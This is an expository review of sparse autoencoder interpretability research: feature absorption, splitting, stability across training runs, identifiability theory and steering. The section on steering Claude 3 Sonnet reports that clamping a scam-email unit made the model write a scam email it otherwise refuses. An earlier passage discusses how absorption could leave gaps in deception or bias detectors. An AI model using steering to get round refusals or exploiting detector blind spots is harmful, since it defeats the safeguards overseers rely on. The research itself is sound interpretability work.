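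To count such cases, Chanin and colleagues took words that the probe classified correctly but that activated none of the main units for the letter. They counted a word as absorbed if one other unit had by far the largest effect on the spelling and that unit's direction overlapped with the probe's. The absorption rate rose as dictionaries became larger or sparser. Absorption occurred in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including the L1 autoencoders they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Their count is probably too low, because it leaves out partial absorption and cases where several units share the general concept. The method also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because the attention layers have by then moved the information to another token.

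### What absorption means for detectors

Someone who uses unit 6510 to find words starting with S will miss "short" every time. Unlike random misses, these don't average out over a long text, and the unit's strongest examples don't reveal them. Absorption may also help explain why Tian and colleagues found that average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew.

Chanin and colleagues worry that units for bias or deception could have similar gaps. They are extrapolating from spelling, where "short" always starts with S. Abstract concepts seldom occur together so consistently, so partial absorption seems more likely. A detector could still fail if the unit's weakened activation fell below its alarm threshold.

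Absorption also makes it harder to remove a concept from the model's activations. In the example with p and m, setting the general unit to zero changes nothing when c is present, because the unit was already at zero and m still supplies p at full strength. Removing p completely, or explaining how the model uses it, requires finding every unit that has absorbed it.

A linear probe avoids the problem where labelled examples exist, and it was more accurate than any single unit on the spelling task. Some splits are harmless. Chanin and colleagues found one unit for words starting with a capital L and another for words starting with a lowercase l. Anyone who wants both can use the two units together.

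### Matryoshka autoencoders and other remedies

Tying the encoder to the decoder would rule out the solution in the example, because the general unit's encoder row would have to be p, which gives a reading of 1 whether or not c is present. But tying also prevents the encoder from correcting for interference between overlapping directions, so Bricken and colleagues left the encoder and decoder untied.

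Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the training loss instead. Their autoencoders divide the dictionary into nested parts, each containing the previous part and some additional units, up to the full dictionary. Each part must reconstruct the activation vector using only its own units, and training minimises the sum of the reconstruction errors.

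Suppose the general unit is in the first part and the specific unit only in a later one. When p and c are both present, the first part has a squared error of 1 if the general unit is active and 2 if it is inactive. Turning the general unit off reduces the penalty by at most 0.59λ, so it stays active for ordinary values of λ. Because the general unit already represents p, the later unit's direction doesn't need to include it. Absorption can still occur between two units in the same part.

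The effect is easy to see in a small transformer trained on children's stories. A standard dictionary of 300 units had one for female words, which was active on "she", "girl" and names such as "Lily" and "Sue". In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding unit was not active on "Lily", which had its own unit. A Matryoshka autoencoder with 25,000 units kept the general unit intact and also had units for the two names.

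Bussmann and colleagues trained dictionaries of 65,536 units for Gemma-2-2B, with nested parts of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720 units. The results below are for an average of 40 active units per token.

| Measure | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Units needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Explained variance | 70% | 72% |

The Matryoshka dictionaries took about 50 per cent longer to train, and their units were about as easy for a language model to describe as BatchTopK units. They did better than all six alternatives in tests that remove one concept and check that others remain. Their scores on most tests held steady or improved as the dictionaries grew, while the alternatives' scores often got worse. These tests come from SAEBench, and Chanin later judged some SAEBench tests unreliable, but noise is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference in absorption.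 The absorption test covers only first letters, so it does not show how well the method prevents absorption of more abstract concepts.

The penalty scores each activation vector separately, so the usual loss does not reward a unit for being active on every input that contains its concept. Other remedies address this limitation. *C²R* (2026) adds a training term that encourages such consistency and reports much less splitting and absorption without worse reconstruction. *Tree SAE* (2026) trains an autoencoder to learn a hierarchy of concepts directly. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) tested current methods on images and found that the units were a reasonable basis for hierarchies, but that both complete and gradual absorption still damaged them systematically.

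### Is there a right size?

Bricken and colleagues saw splitting mainly as progress. They conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would contain an ideal set of "true features", many of them in clusters of close relatives. A smaller dictionary would cover the same ground with fewer, less specific units, so the exact number of units would matter little. The narrower units support this view because they often lead to different predictions, as those for "the" do, and because the kinds of base64 text they separate really do differ.

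Results from Claude 3 Sonnet also suggest that larger dictionaries find real but rarer concepts. Templeton and colleagues found that the rarer a concept is, the larger a dictionary generally must be to have a unit for it. One of their smaller dictionaries had a broad San Francisco unit, while the largest had separate units for the Golden Gate Bridge, Alcatraz and the Presidio. But having a direction for each common combination of concepts would also lower the penalty, so a sensible description of a unit does not prove that the model itself represents the narrower concept separately.

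Leask and colleagues doubt that any dictionary size yields a canonical set of units, meaning a unique and complete set whose units can't be broken down further. They tested completeness by moving units from larger dictionaries into smaller ones, using eight dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 units for GPT-2 small and two for Gemma 2 2B. If adding a unit lowers the reconstruction error, the smaller dictionary was missing information. If the error rises, the unit duplicates information the smaller dictionary already had, and has to replace the similar units instead.

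Bussmann and colleagues found both new units and variants of old ones in the larger dictionaries, so the smaller dictionaries were incomplete, but each larger one partly repeated what they had captured. When the dictionary doubled in size, only about a third of its units were new. If a dictionary of 1,000 units kept them all and added 1,000 new ones, half would be new. With only a third new, about 1,330 of the 2,000 are variants of the old 1,000.

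Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first to find out whether its units could be broken down. It split the direction of an Einstein unit into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Many such parts resembled units in smaller dictionaries, as one would expect if the penalty had merged general concepts into specific directions. These results are good evidence that these dictionaries were not canonical, but weaker evidence that no canonical dictionary exists, and the researchers say they are uncertain whether one does. They recommend trying several dictionary sizes and using the one that suits the task.

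### The atomic theory

Peng and colleagues defend the idea of a single underlying dictionary. Their theory of sparse sums of fixed features, which they call "atomic", predicts that larger dictionaries keep the units for common features and add units for rarer ones. A well-trained dictionary of m units should recover a feature if that feature occurs more often, by some constant factor, than all the features outside the m most common combined.

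This guarantee is weak. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as 1/i², the guarantee covers only about 64 features for a dictionary of 4,096 units, ignoring the constant factor. In simulations, autoencoders recovered a much larger share of the features.

To test the theory, Peng and colleagues trained TopK dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 units on two embedding models, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B. They counted two directions as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. About 73 per cent of the directions in the 4,096-unit Gemini dictionary had a match in every larger one, as did 69 per cent in the Nemotron dictionary. When they instead compared what activated the units, the figures were 60 and 66 per cent. Units for common features were more likely to persist, as predicted. Larger dictionaries also had about as many broad units as smaller ones,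 which would not happen if every broad unit kept splitting.

More surprisingly, the theory predicts that general units lost through splitting should return once the dictionary is large enough. For each two-letter beginning, the table shows the share of words that activate the Gemini unit for words starting with "a".

| Units in the dictionary | "ab" | "ah" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 100% | 88% | 99% |
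| 2,048 | 24% | 100% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 100% | 93% | 98% |

At 2,048 units, the directions for "ab", "ap" and "as" each contained a substantial share of the general "a" direction, as in the arithmetic above. Peng and colleagues call such mixtures molecules. One molecule can cover a whole family of concepts in the smallest dictionaries, while the general and specific concepts have separate units in the largest. The median cosine between the directions for different beginnings fell from 0.144 at 32,768 units to 0.008 at 131,072, so these units no longer shared a component.

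The same account explains some polysemantic units. One unit in the 4,096-unit dictionary responded to the word "transform", to electrical transformers and to the Transformers films. The largest dictionary had separate units for these.

The dictionaries also differed in their number of active units, which rose from 32 in the smaller ones to 128 in the largest. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller dictionaries more active units too, the dip in the table disappeared. They conclude that splitting may be mainly caused by overly tight sparsity, and suggest that the L1 penalty used for Claude 3 Sonnet was too strong. This fits the arithmetic, in which all the benefit of merging comes from the sparsity term.

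Chanin and colleagues' results seem to conflict with Peng and colleagues' prediction that general units return in large dictionaries. Chanin and colleagues saw more absorption in wider dictionaries and found that changing the size or sparsity was not enough to remove it. Their dictionaries may have been in the middle range, where general units have disappeared but not yet returned. This is hard to test because the theory does not predict the size at which they should return. Chanin and colleagues' proof also assumes that the general and specific concepts have equal strength, which allows exact merging. Peng and colleagues allow the specific concept to be stronger, which makes complete absorption inexact, so keeping both units can reduce the loss in a large dictionary.

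The evidence for the atomic theory is strongest for common concepts in embedding models. Peng and colleagues have not tested it on residual streams or with an L1 penalty. About 30 per cent of the smaller dictionary's directions did not persist. Even those that did might reflect stable combinations in the text rather than basic parts of the model.

### Concepts that need more than one dimension

Some concepts may occupy a plane or a curved surface rather than a single direction with a strength. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in order around one circle and the months around another. They call a multi-dimensional feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into independent parts or into parts that never occur together. A position on a circle can't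 be split this way because each coordinate limits the values the other can take, whereas latitude and longitude might be separable.

An L1 penalty splits a circular arrangement, such as that of the days of the week, into separate directions. The penalty on a unit-length vector halfway between two perpendicular axes is 1.41 if the dictionary uses both axes, but 1 if the vector has its own direction. With enough units, each day will therefore have its own direction. If the seven days are evenly spaced, neighbouring directions have a cosine of 0.62. This looks like ordinary splitting, but there is no general unit to recover, and no single unit carries any information about the order of the days.

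Engels and colleagues used this pattern to find the circles. They grouped units with similar directions, reconstructed the activations from one group at a time, and looked at the shapes that appeared. The same cause could partly explain the clusters seen by Bricken and colleagues, who suggest that units for a token in a context, such as the many units for "the", might form a two-dimensional family, with the token as one dimension and the context as the other.

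Researchers disagree about whether the space between the days means anything. Engels and colleagues report that Mistral 7B's circle reflects a continuous notion of time. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) examines whether activations that fall between two days have moved around the circle or have only shifted with the surrounding text. It substitutes each of the seven days in turn into passages that end in a weekday, leaving the rest unchanged. The paper favours a separate spoke for each day, in which case seven units would describe the weekdays correctly.

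Peng and colleagues argue that atomic features can produce curved shapes. If the activations of several units rise and fall together in a regular way, their sum can trace a curve even when their directions are unrelated. In their embedding models, small sets of units reproduced such shapes for dates and colours. A curve in the activations therefore does not prove that the model has a multi-dimensional feature.

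## Whether retraining gives the same directions

An autoencoder starts from random weights, so a second run on the same activations may end with a different dictionary. In that case, the Arabic unit could be an accident of one run. Training an autoencoder on a second transformer is a separate test, because the result also depends on whether both transformers learned the same things. Theorists set a stricter standard than either test. They look for conditions under which only one dictionary fits the data, so that every successful run must find it.

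### Matching units across two transformers

Bricken and colleagues trained a second one-layer transformer on the same text from different starting weights, then trained an autoencoder on its MLP layer. They compared the units' activations because the neurons of the two transformers have no common order, which would make comparing directions meaningless. For each unit in A/1, they found the unit in the second dictionary whose activations on the same text correlated best with its own. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons matched in the same way. The Arabic unit A/1/3450 had a correlation of 0.91 with its counterpart.

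Each unit had thousands of candidate matches and each neuron only 512, so a good match was easier to find for a unit. The gap therefore somewhat overstates the units' advantage, but a correlation of 0.91 for such a rare concept is too high to be due to chance.

Matched units had less similar effects on the logits. The correlation between their effects counts every token in the vocabulary equally, but most tokens are so unlikely in a given context that changing their logits hardly affects the loss, so training leaves those values largely arbitrary. The transformer also produces tens of thousands of logits from a residual stream of only 128 dimensions, so a unit that raises the logits of Arabic characters will also change those of many unrelated tokens, and will do so differently in each model.

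Suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and two matched units raise the same 100 Arabic tokens by 5. If each unit also shifts every token by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.5, their effects correlate at only about 0.17. A weak correlation across the whole vocabulary is therefore poor evidence that two units differ. Comparing the tokens each unit raises most would be a fairer test.

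### The same transformer with new starting weights

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) kept the transformer, the data and its order fixed, and changed only the autoencoder's starting weights. Their main test used TopK autoencoders with 32,768 units, trained on the output of an MLP layer in Pythia-160M.

One study paired the units of two dictionaries with the Hungarian algorithm, which gives each unit a different partner and maximises the average cosine similarity between partners. It did this once with the decoder directions and once with the encoder rows, and counted a unit as shared if it had the same partner both times and both cosines were at least 0.7. Only 42 per cent of units were shared. For a dictionary of 131,072 units on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent.

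The share of unmatched units fell only slowly as Paulo and Belrose compared more runs. With nine dictionaries, about 35 per cent of the units in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight, and the trend suggested that some would remain unmatched however many runs were added. Shared units had better automated descriptions on average, but some unshared ones were easy to describe, so a single run misses some readable units. One unshared unit responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 for accuracy. The most similar unit in another run, with a cosine similarity of 0.10, responded to single characters inside longer words.

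The share of units that runs had in common fell as dictionaries grew and as more units were active per token, and it rose with longer training. Paulo and Belrose infer that absorption is not the main cause of the differences between runs, since absorption gets worse when fewer units are active. They attribute the differences to the loss function's many local minima. TopK may add to the problem because its code changes abruptly when one unit replaces another in the top k.

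*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* reports that standard and Gated autoencoders trained with an L1 penalty agreed more across runs than TopK ones. The comparison used dictionaries of 16,384 units trained on the residual stream of GPT-2. The paper defines a unit as stable if at least 95 per cent of other runs contain a unit whose cosine similarity to it is at least 0.7, and unstable if at most 5 per cent do.

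| Autoencoder | Active units per token | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 62 | 0.83 | 81% | 0.3% |
| L1 | 91 | 0.86 | 76% | 0.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.88 | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.86 | 62% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.89 | 52% | 9.8% |

With about 60 active units, L1 autoencoders are much more stable than TopK ones but reconstruct worse. Worse reconstruction does not explain all of this stability, because L1 is still more stable when the two reconstruct about equally well, although it then needs nearly three times as many active units (91 against 32).

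### Why other studies report more agreement

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that the pessimism has gone too far. They matched dictionaries for Pythia-160M and averaged the cosines over all pairs. They consider the average for TopK autoencoders, 0.80, high. This does not contradict the 42 per cent, since an average can be high while many units miss a threshold. For example, the average would also be 0.80 if two thirds of the pairs had a cosine of 0.95 and the rest 0.5. Song and colleagues used a smaller dictionary, ignored the encoder, and chose the training settings that gave the most agreement, so their figure is closer to a best case.

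A language model rated the similarity of matched units' descriptions on a scale from 1 to 10. Pairs with cosines above about 0.58 averaged 8.3, and pairs with cosines near 0.1 averaged 1.7, which suggests that the cosine is a meaningful measure of how similar two units are.

Song and colleagues found that TopK dictionaries agreed more than standard L1 ones, which conflicts with the GPT-2 experiments, where L1 did much better. Many units in Song and colleagues' L1 dictionaries were almost never active, and such units match badly because training has barely moved them from their random starting points. The GPT-2 experiments included an extra loss to revive dead units, which may explain the difference. Whether L1 is more stable therefore seems to depend on how well the training method keeps units active.

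Frequency also matters within a dictionary. In Song and colleagues' TopK runs, the average cosine rose from 0.51 for the rarest units to 0.96 for the most common, which fits the atomic theory of Peng and colleagues. But Paulo and Belrose found some unmatched units that were active more often than typical shared ones.

More data also increases agreement. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* compares dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B with a reference trained on 500 million tokens, using Paulo and Belrose's strict criterion. In a standard L1 dictionary, 28 per cent of the units matched the reference after training on 5 million tokens, and 47 per cent after 50 million. For BatchTopK the share rose from 2 to 29 per cent. Reconstruction was already close to the reference with these smaller amounts of data, so a dictionary can reconstruct activations well even though its directions would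 still change with more training data.

Longer training does not remove the disagreement entirely. In the GPT-2 experiments, the share of TopK units that were unstable levelled off at about 8 per cent, even after 10 billion tokens.

### A stable core and shifting remainder

Unstable units, which appear in only some training runs, contribute less than their number suggests. The GPT-2 researchers trained 96 TopK autoencoders that differed only in their starting weights, then deleted units from the reconstructions. Unstable units are active less often, so the researchers deleted four of them for every stable one. Deleting the stable units still damaged both the reconstruction and the model's next-token predictions much more.

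Stable and unstable units also respond to different things. Automated descriptions of unstable units mentioned substrings 39 per cent of the time and phrases 4 per cent of the time. For stable units, the figures were 11 and 32 per cent.

Taken together, the directions of the unstable units still occupy a smaller part of the activation space than those of the stable units, and that part is largely the same in every run, so the unstable units are not random noise. The runs seem to find the same region but divide it up differently. Similarly, in the earlier example, the points spread evenly around a circle did not determine the angle of the dictionary.

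The researchers reproduced the effect with artificial data in 32 dimensions. Eighty true directions could point anywhere in the space, and another 20 lay in one plane. Independent runs recovered nearly all of the 80, but a unit representing the plane reappeared in another run only about a quarter of the time. Crowding in a small subspace is therefore enough to cause instability, though the researchers do not claim it causes every case in language models.

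They also collected units from several runs and used those that recurred most to start a new autoencoder. After brief training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary one, and its units were more stable. But some of its directions became less stable during that training, so the reconstruction loss may itself favour a few directions that differ from run to run.

### Penalising the weights

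A simpler way to increase agreement is to penalise large weights. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) added a small multiple of the sum of the squared weights to the loss of TopK autoencoders for Pythia-70M. They kept the decoder columns at length one, so in practice the penalty acted only on the encoder.

Across three runs, the share of live units that met the strict matching criterion rose from under 2 per cent to about 35 per cent. Steering (adding a unit's direction to the residual stream while the model generates text) also worked more often. A language model judged that the text moved towards the unit's described concept in 13.0 per cent of cases, up from 6.3 per cent. Automated interpretability scores hardly changed, so they did not reflect the difference in stability.

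The penalty also left only 1,699 of the 16,384 units in use when 40 were active per token, and smaller dictionaries agree more between training runs anyway. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from this reduction, but they did not train an ordinary dictionary of about 1,700 units to check. The number of shared units still rose, from about 330 (2 per cent of 16,384) to about 600 (35 per cent of 1,699). But the unpenalised baseline of 2 per cent is far below Paulo and Belrose's 42 per cent, so the improvement might be smaller with a better training recipe.

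Another weakness of the steering result is that Jedryszek and Crook steered only units with a valid description. They sampled 300 units from each dictionary and steered all of those from the ordinary one but only 185 from the penalised one. If the other 115 had all failed, the penalised dictionary's success rate would have been 8.0 per cent, barely above the baseline.

### What theory guarantees

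A dictionary is identifiable if the data determine it up to reordering and rescaling, which leave the reconstructions unchanged if the codes change to match. *Understanding AI from the Inside* defines identifiability as recovery of the true dictionary behind the activations. Nobody can check that in a language model, so Nelson and colleagues require only that independent runs agree. Runs that all recovered the true dictionary would agree, but agreement doesn't prove that they recovered it.

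Song and colleagues apply a classical uniqueness theorem to TopK autoencoders. The theorem covers dictionaries that satisfy the spark condition, meaning that no two codes with at most k active units produce the same vector. If two such dictionaries both exactly reconstruct a sufficiently varied dataset, they must be the same. The theorem's dataset is enormous, with more than 10¹⁹⁰ codes for 4,096 units with 40 active. Smaller datasets may be enough in practice, but the theorem also requires exact reconstruction, which real autoencoders never achieve.

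Nelson and colleagues prove a version that tolerates errors. They assume that both autoencoders reconstruct almost every vector to within a small error, and that the directions active on any two inputs are, taken together, close to perpendicular. They also assume that the units are active in varied combinations, so that no two always appear together, and that the strengths within each combination vary freely. Under these assumptions, the two dictionaries and their codes agree up to order and sign, with a discrepancy that shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does. While formalising the proof in Lean, a proof checker, they discovered that their original assumption about strengths was too weak, and replaced it.

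The theorem covers codes separately because two autoencoders can have identical directions and still use different units for the same input. Consider a dictionary with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). The vector (1.4, 1.4) is 1.4 times the first plus 1.4 times the second, but it is also the third plus the fourth. Both codes have two active units and no error, so a TopK loss is the same for both. An L1 penalty is lower for the second code, whose activations add up to 2 rather than 2.8, but a one-pass encoder may not find that code.

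Nelson and colleagues found this kind of disagreement in Pythia-160M. Matched directions from two TopK runs had an average cosine of 0.81. But of the units active on a token in either run, only 40 per cent were active in both, or about 23 of the 40 units active in each run. Someone who explained a sentence by listing its active units would therefore get a noticeably different list after retraining. Allowing negative activations raised the overlap to 63 per cent. A more powerful encoder gave the best reconstruction but lowered the overlap to 38 per cent, a drop they attribute to difficulties in training. They tested only TopK autoencoders and variants, so the size of the effect under an L1 penalty is unknown.

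These theorems apply to activations that are sparse sums. In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) ask when a network would produce such activations. They study classifiers trained on labelled data in which a softmax converts weighted sums of hidden variables into label probabilities. If the network has at least as many dimensions as the labels depend on, the part of its best representation that affects the labels is a linear function of the hidden variables. Even when there are many more hidden variables than dimensions, each variable can be recovered individually if only a few are nonzero at a time and the weighted sums satisfy the spark condition.

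This gives a reason to expect sparse, linear features in some trained networks. Next-token prediction is also a kind of classification with a softmax, but whether text fits the model's other assumptions is an open question. The result applies to a perfectly trained network, and it proves that a correct sparse code exists and is unique, but not that an autoencoder will find it. Zhou and Klindt prove that when a representation has too few dimensions for everything the labels depend on, the best representation is generally not linear.

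### From "it recurs" to "it is real"

A unit found in every run is not necessarily part of the transformer, because runs can also agree when they have something else in common, such as their starting weights. Google used the same random seed for every autoencoder in its first Gemma Scope collection, and Paulo and Belrose warn that this probably contributed to another group's success in matching units between neighbouring layers. The runs compared in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, which used different amounts of data, may also have shared starting weights. Two of the three matched pairs printed in the paper have the same unit number in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely if the runs had started from different weights.

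The training method can also produce the same error every time. Absorption can recur because the training objective favours merging directions in every run. The usual threshold would not detect all such mergers. In the earlier example, the merged direction had a cosine of 0.71 with the general one, which is enough to count as a match. Principal component analysis is an extreme case, since it always gives the same directions for the same data, whether or not they are interpretable.

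Patterns in the text could also explain the stable units, and a second transformer does not rule this out if it learned from the same text. A transformer with random weights is a more informative control. When the GPT-2 researchers trained autoencoders on an untrained GPT-2, most of the stable units disappeared, although the automated descriptions could still score well. The text and the autoencoder training method were therefore not enough to produce most of the stable units in that experiment. Stability can thus help distinguish a trained model from an untrained one when description scores do not. The result shows that the stable units depend on what GPT-2 learned, but it does not show that GPT-2 computes with those particular directions.

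A unit's failure to recur also does not prove that it is false. Song and colleagues trained dictionaries of 160 units on artificial data with only 80 true features. Each dictionary matched the true features with an average cosine similarity of 0.95, but the dictionaries matched one another at only 0.77. The dictionaries differed because the surplus units allowed several good ways to represent the same feature.

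## Whether the model uses the directions

A direction can have a clear description and appear in every training run, yet play no part in how the transformer predicts text. This can happen because the autoencoder is trained only on activation vectors, not on how later weights use them. In Bricken and colleagues' model, most dimensions of the activation space cannot affect the output, but the autoencoder will still assign a unit to a pattern in those dimensions if doing so lowers the training loss.

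To find out whether a direction matters, researchers have to change it inside the running model and look at the output. Bricken and colleagues did this with the Arabic unit, both by removing it and by fixing it at a high value. They noted that its logit weights alone could overstate its effect if its activations were too small for the weights to matter, if it were active only where other units made the same tokens extremely unlikely, or if the calculation poorly approximated the normalisation step before the logits. Removing the unit on real text avoids all three problems, and the results agreed with the weights.

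### How much of the layer the dictionary keeps

Tests on single units don't show how much of the layer's work the whole dictionary covers. To measure that, researchers replace the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, run the rest of the model and see how much worse it predicts text. They compare the damage with what happens when they set the activations to zero:

loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with reconstruction) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

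Suppose a model's loss is 3.00 normally, 4.00 when the layer's activations are set to zero, and 3.21 when they are replaced with the reconstruction. Zeroing the activations raises the loss by 1.00 and the reconstruction raises it by 0.21, so the loss recovered is 79 per cent.

A/1, the main dictionary of 4,096 units, recovered 79 per cent of the loss, and the dictionary of 131,072 units recovered 94.5 per cent. Bricken and colleagues advised taking both numbers "with a significant grain of salt", mainly because they expect a long tail of rare features, so that each further percentage point takes more units than the last. Their results fit this, since using 32 times as many units cut the missing share only from 21 to 5.5 per cent. They also thought that some polysemanticity might go unnoticed in weak activations and that not every unit was cleanly interpretable, so the share of loss recovered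 does not directly measure how much of the layer is understood.

Zero is also a weak baseline. The rest of the model was never trained with an all-zero layer, so its predictions may become very bad, and almost any reconstruction will look good by comparison. If replacing every activation vector with the average vector gave a loss of 3.50 in the example, the same reconstruction would recover only 58 per cent of the difference between that loss and the original. The problem is worse for the residual stream of a deep model, where setting the activations to zero removes everything the earlier layers have computed.

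A high score means that the reconstruction keeps the information the rest of the model uses, but the measure does not test individual directions. The 512 neurons themselves would recover 100 per cent, and so would any rotated set of 512 perpendicular directions if their activations could be negative.

Bricken and colleagues suggested a stricter test, in which a language model predicts each unit's activation from its description and the predictions replace the real activations. This would measure how much of the layer the descriptions explain. They estimated that running the test directly on 100,000 units would cost $12,500 to $25,000 per 4,096-token passage at 2023 prices.

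When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the residual stream after one of Pythia-70M's six layers with its reconstruction, perplexity on the Pile rose from 25 to 40. The model became as uncertain as if it were choosing among 40 equally likely tokens instead of 25. This raised the loss by ln(40/25), or 0.47. They concluded that their dictionaries did not capture all the information in the activations.

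It is less clear what the missing part contains. Some of it is strength lost to shrinkage, some probably belongs to features too rare for the dictionary, and some may come from features that are not directions at all. Wes Gurnee, in work cited by Templeton and colleagues, tested the effect of removing this remainder from a model's activations. The paper's title calls the errors "(empirically) pathological", so the remainder does not seem to be harmless noise. An explanation that lists only the active units may therefore leave out something the model depends on.

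### Changing an answer through a few units

Cunningham and colleagues tested whether a small number of units control a particular behaviour. They used sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", which the model should complete with "Bob". They then ran the model on a second version with a different name, such as "Vanessa", in place of "Bob", and saved the activations of all the units at every token. Finally, they ran the first sentence again and gave some of its units the activations from the second. At each token, the patched vector was

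x′ = x + (f′₁ − f₁)d₁ + (f′₂ − f₂)d₂ + …

where f comes from the first sentence, f′ from the second, and the sum covers only the chosen units. If one unit has an activation of 3 with "Bob" and 0 with "Vanessa", and another has 0 and 2, the patch subtracts three times the first direction and adds twice the second.

They chose the units with an existing search algorithm, which ranked units by how much patching each one moved the model's predictions towards those for the second sentence, averaged over 50 examples. They measured the remaining distance by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with components from principal component analysis (PCA) and with a dictionary trained without the L1 penalty.

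On layer 11 of Pythia-410M, the sparse dictionaries needed fewer patches than PCA to come equally close to the target predictions, and they changed the activations less. The dictionary trained without a penalty had no such advantage. It used the same kind of network on the same activations, so the gain must come from sparsity and not from the autoencoder's design. This result is some of the most direct evidence that the penalty leads to directions that match how a model divides up a task.

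The patch leaves whatever the dictionary cannot reconstruct as it was in the first sentence, so even patching every unit does not fully reach the target. A stronger penalty (higher λ) made the reconstruction less accurate, so patching stopped further from the target. The experiment also covers only one very regular task. Cunningham and colleagues expected the result to extend to similar tasks, because the dictionary's training had not favoured this one, but said that this needed more work.

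They also found that removing the apostrophe unit mainly lowered the logit of "s", the token that follows an apostrophe in "let's" and in possessives. To find what activates the closing-bracket unit in the last layer, they took 20 passages in which it was strongly active, removed each unit of the previous layer in turn and recorded how far the bracket unit's activation fell. Repeating this for earlier layers gave a tree of units that lead to a closing bracket. The tree shows that units affect one another inside the model, which measuring one unit's effect on the logits cannot show.

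### Steering Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues trained three L1 autoencoders, with about 1, 4 and 34 million units, on Claude 3 Sonnet, a model Anthropic was then offering to customers. Each autoencoder explained at least 65 per cent of the variance, with fewer than 300 units active per token on average. That leaves up to 35 per cent unexplained, a larger share than in the one-layer model.

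Many of the units were much more abstract than those in the one-layer model. The Golden Gate Bridge unit was active on descriptions of the bridge in several languages and on photographs of it, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. Another unit responded to misspelt variable names in Python, C and Scheme code, and to division by zero, but not to spelling mistakes in English prose. A third was active on functions that add numbers, including one that added only by calling another function, but not when the called function multiplied instead.

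Researchers tested the effects of such units by fixing a unit's activation at a multiple of the highest value they had observed on text, then letting the model continue generating.

| Unit | Activation, as a multiple of the maximum | Effect on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | 10 | The model identifies itself as the bridge |
| Errors in code | 3 | Correct code is followed by an error message |
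| Errors in code | −5 | Faulty code is followed by the result it would have had without the fault |
| Functions that add | 5 | The answer for code that multiplies 1 by 2 is 3 |
| Scam emails | 10 | The model writes a scam email that it otherwise refuses to write |

These effects agree well with the descriptions, which the researchers had based only on what activates the units. But the interventions use activations far outside the model's normal range. No text gives a unit ten times its maximum activation, and a ReLU unit's activation can't be negative. A large enough push along a direction can change the output even if the model rarely uses that direction. For example, adding a large multiple of the vector that raises the logit of "bridge" would make almost any model write "bridge". Steering therefore shows that a direction can produce a behaviour. To test whether the model relies on a unit,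 researchers can remove the unit's contribution when it is active at its ordinary strength.

There is some evidence of the second kind for the addition unit. When the model worked out the result of code with an addition function, this unit was among the ten with the highest attributions, which are estimates of each unit's effect on the output. The unit therefore responds to addition, contributes when the model adds, and makes the model add when it should multiply.

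Templeton and colleagues also compared units with a simpler method. For a few concepts, they took the positive and negative examples they had used to find the unit, and subtracted the average activation for the negative examples from the average for the positive ones. They could not interpret any of the resulting directions from the texts that activated them most, and most did not steer the model as expected, even where the unit did. They noted that they had compared the methods only in cases with one or a few examples, and that they did not yet know whether the units' advantage mattered in practice.

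"Scaling Monosemanticity" also notes that nobody can directly measure what researchers want from the method, since reconstruction error and sparsity are only proxies for it. The researchers thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding every feature, and that finding them all with current methods would take more computing power than training Claude did. Some features may also be spread over several layers, so an autoencoder at the middle layer would miss the part that later layers add. And a feature for deception doesn't show that the model deceives, because the model also needs to represent deception to read a novel about it.

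### Finding concepts that researchers can name

If the directions match what the model represents, they might also work better than standard tools in practice. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) by training probes on the model's activations. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether a named athlete plays basketball. Most of the tests used Gemma-2-9B with JumpReLU autoencoders, and the team repeated the main ones on Llama-3.1-8B with TopK autoencoders. The study applied an L1 penalty to the probes' weights, but not in training the autoencoders.

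For each task, the researchers computed the autoencoder's code for the last token of every text and kept the 16 or 128 units whose average activations differed most between the two answers. They trained a logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, on those units and compared it with five common methods that used the activation vectors directly, including logistic regression and a small neural network.

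The comparison imitated the choice a practitioner would face. For each task, the researchers picked the method that did best on validation data and measured it on new test data. They did this once with autoencoder probes among the options and once without. With plenty of balanced data, an autoencoder probe was picked in 14 of the 113 tasks, but having these probes available slightly lowered the average test score. An extra option can lower the score because a method sometimes does best on validation data by luck.

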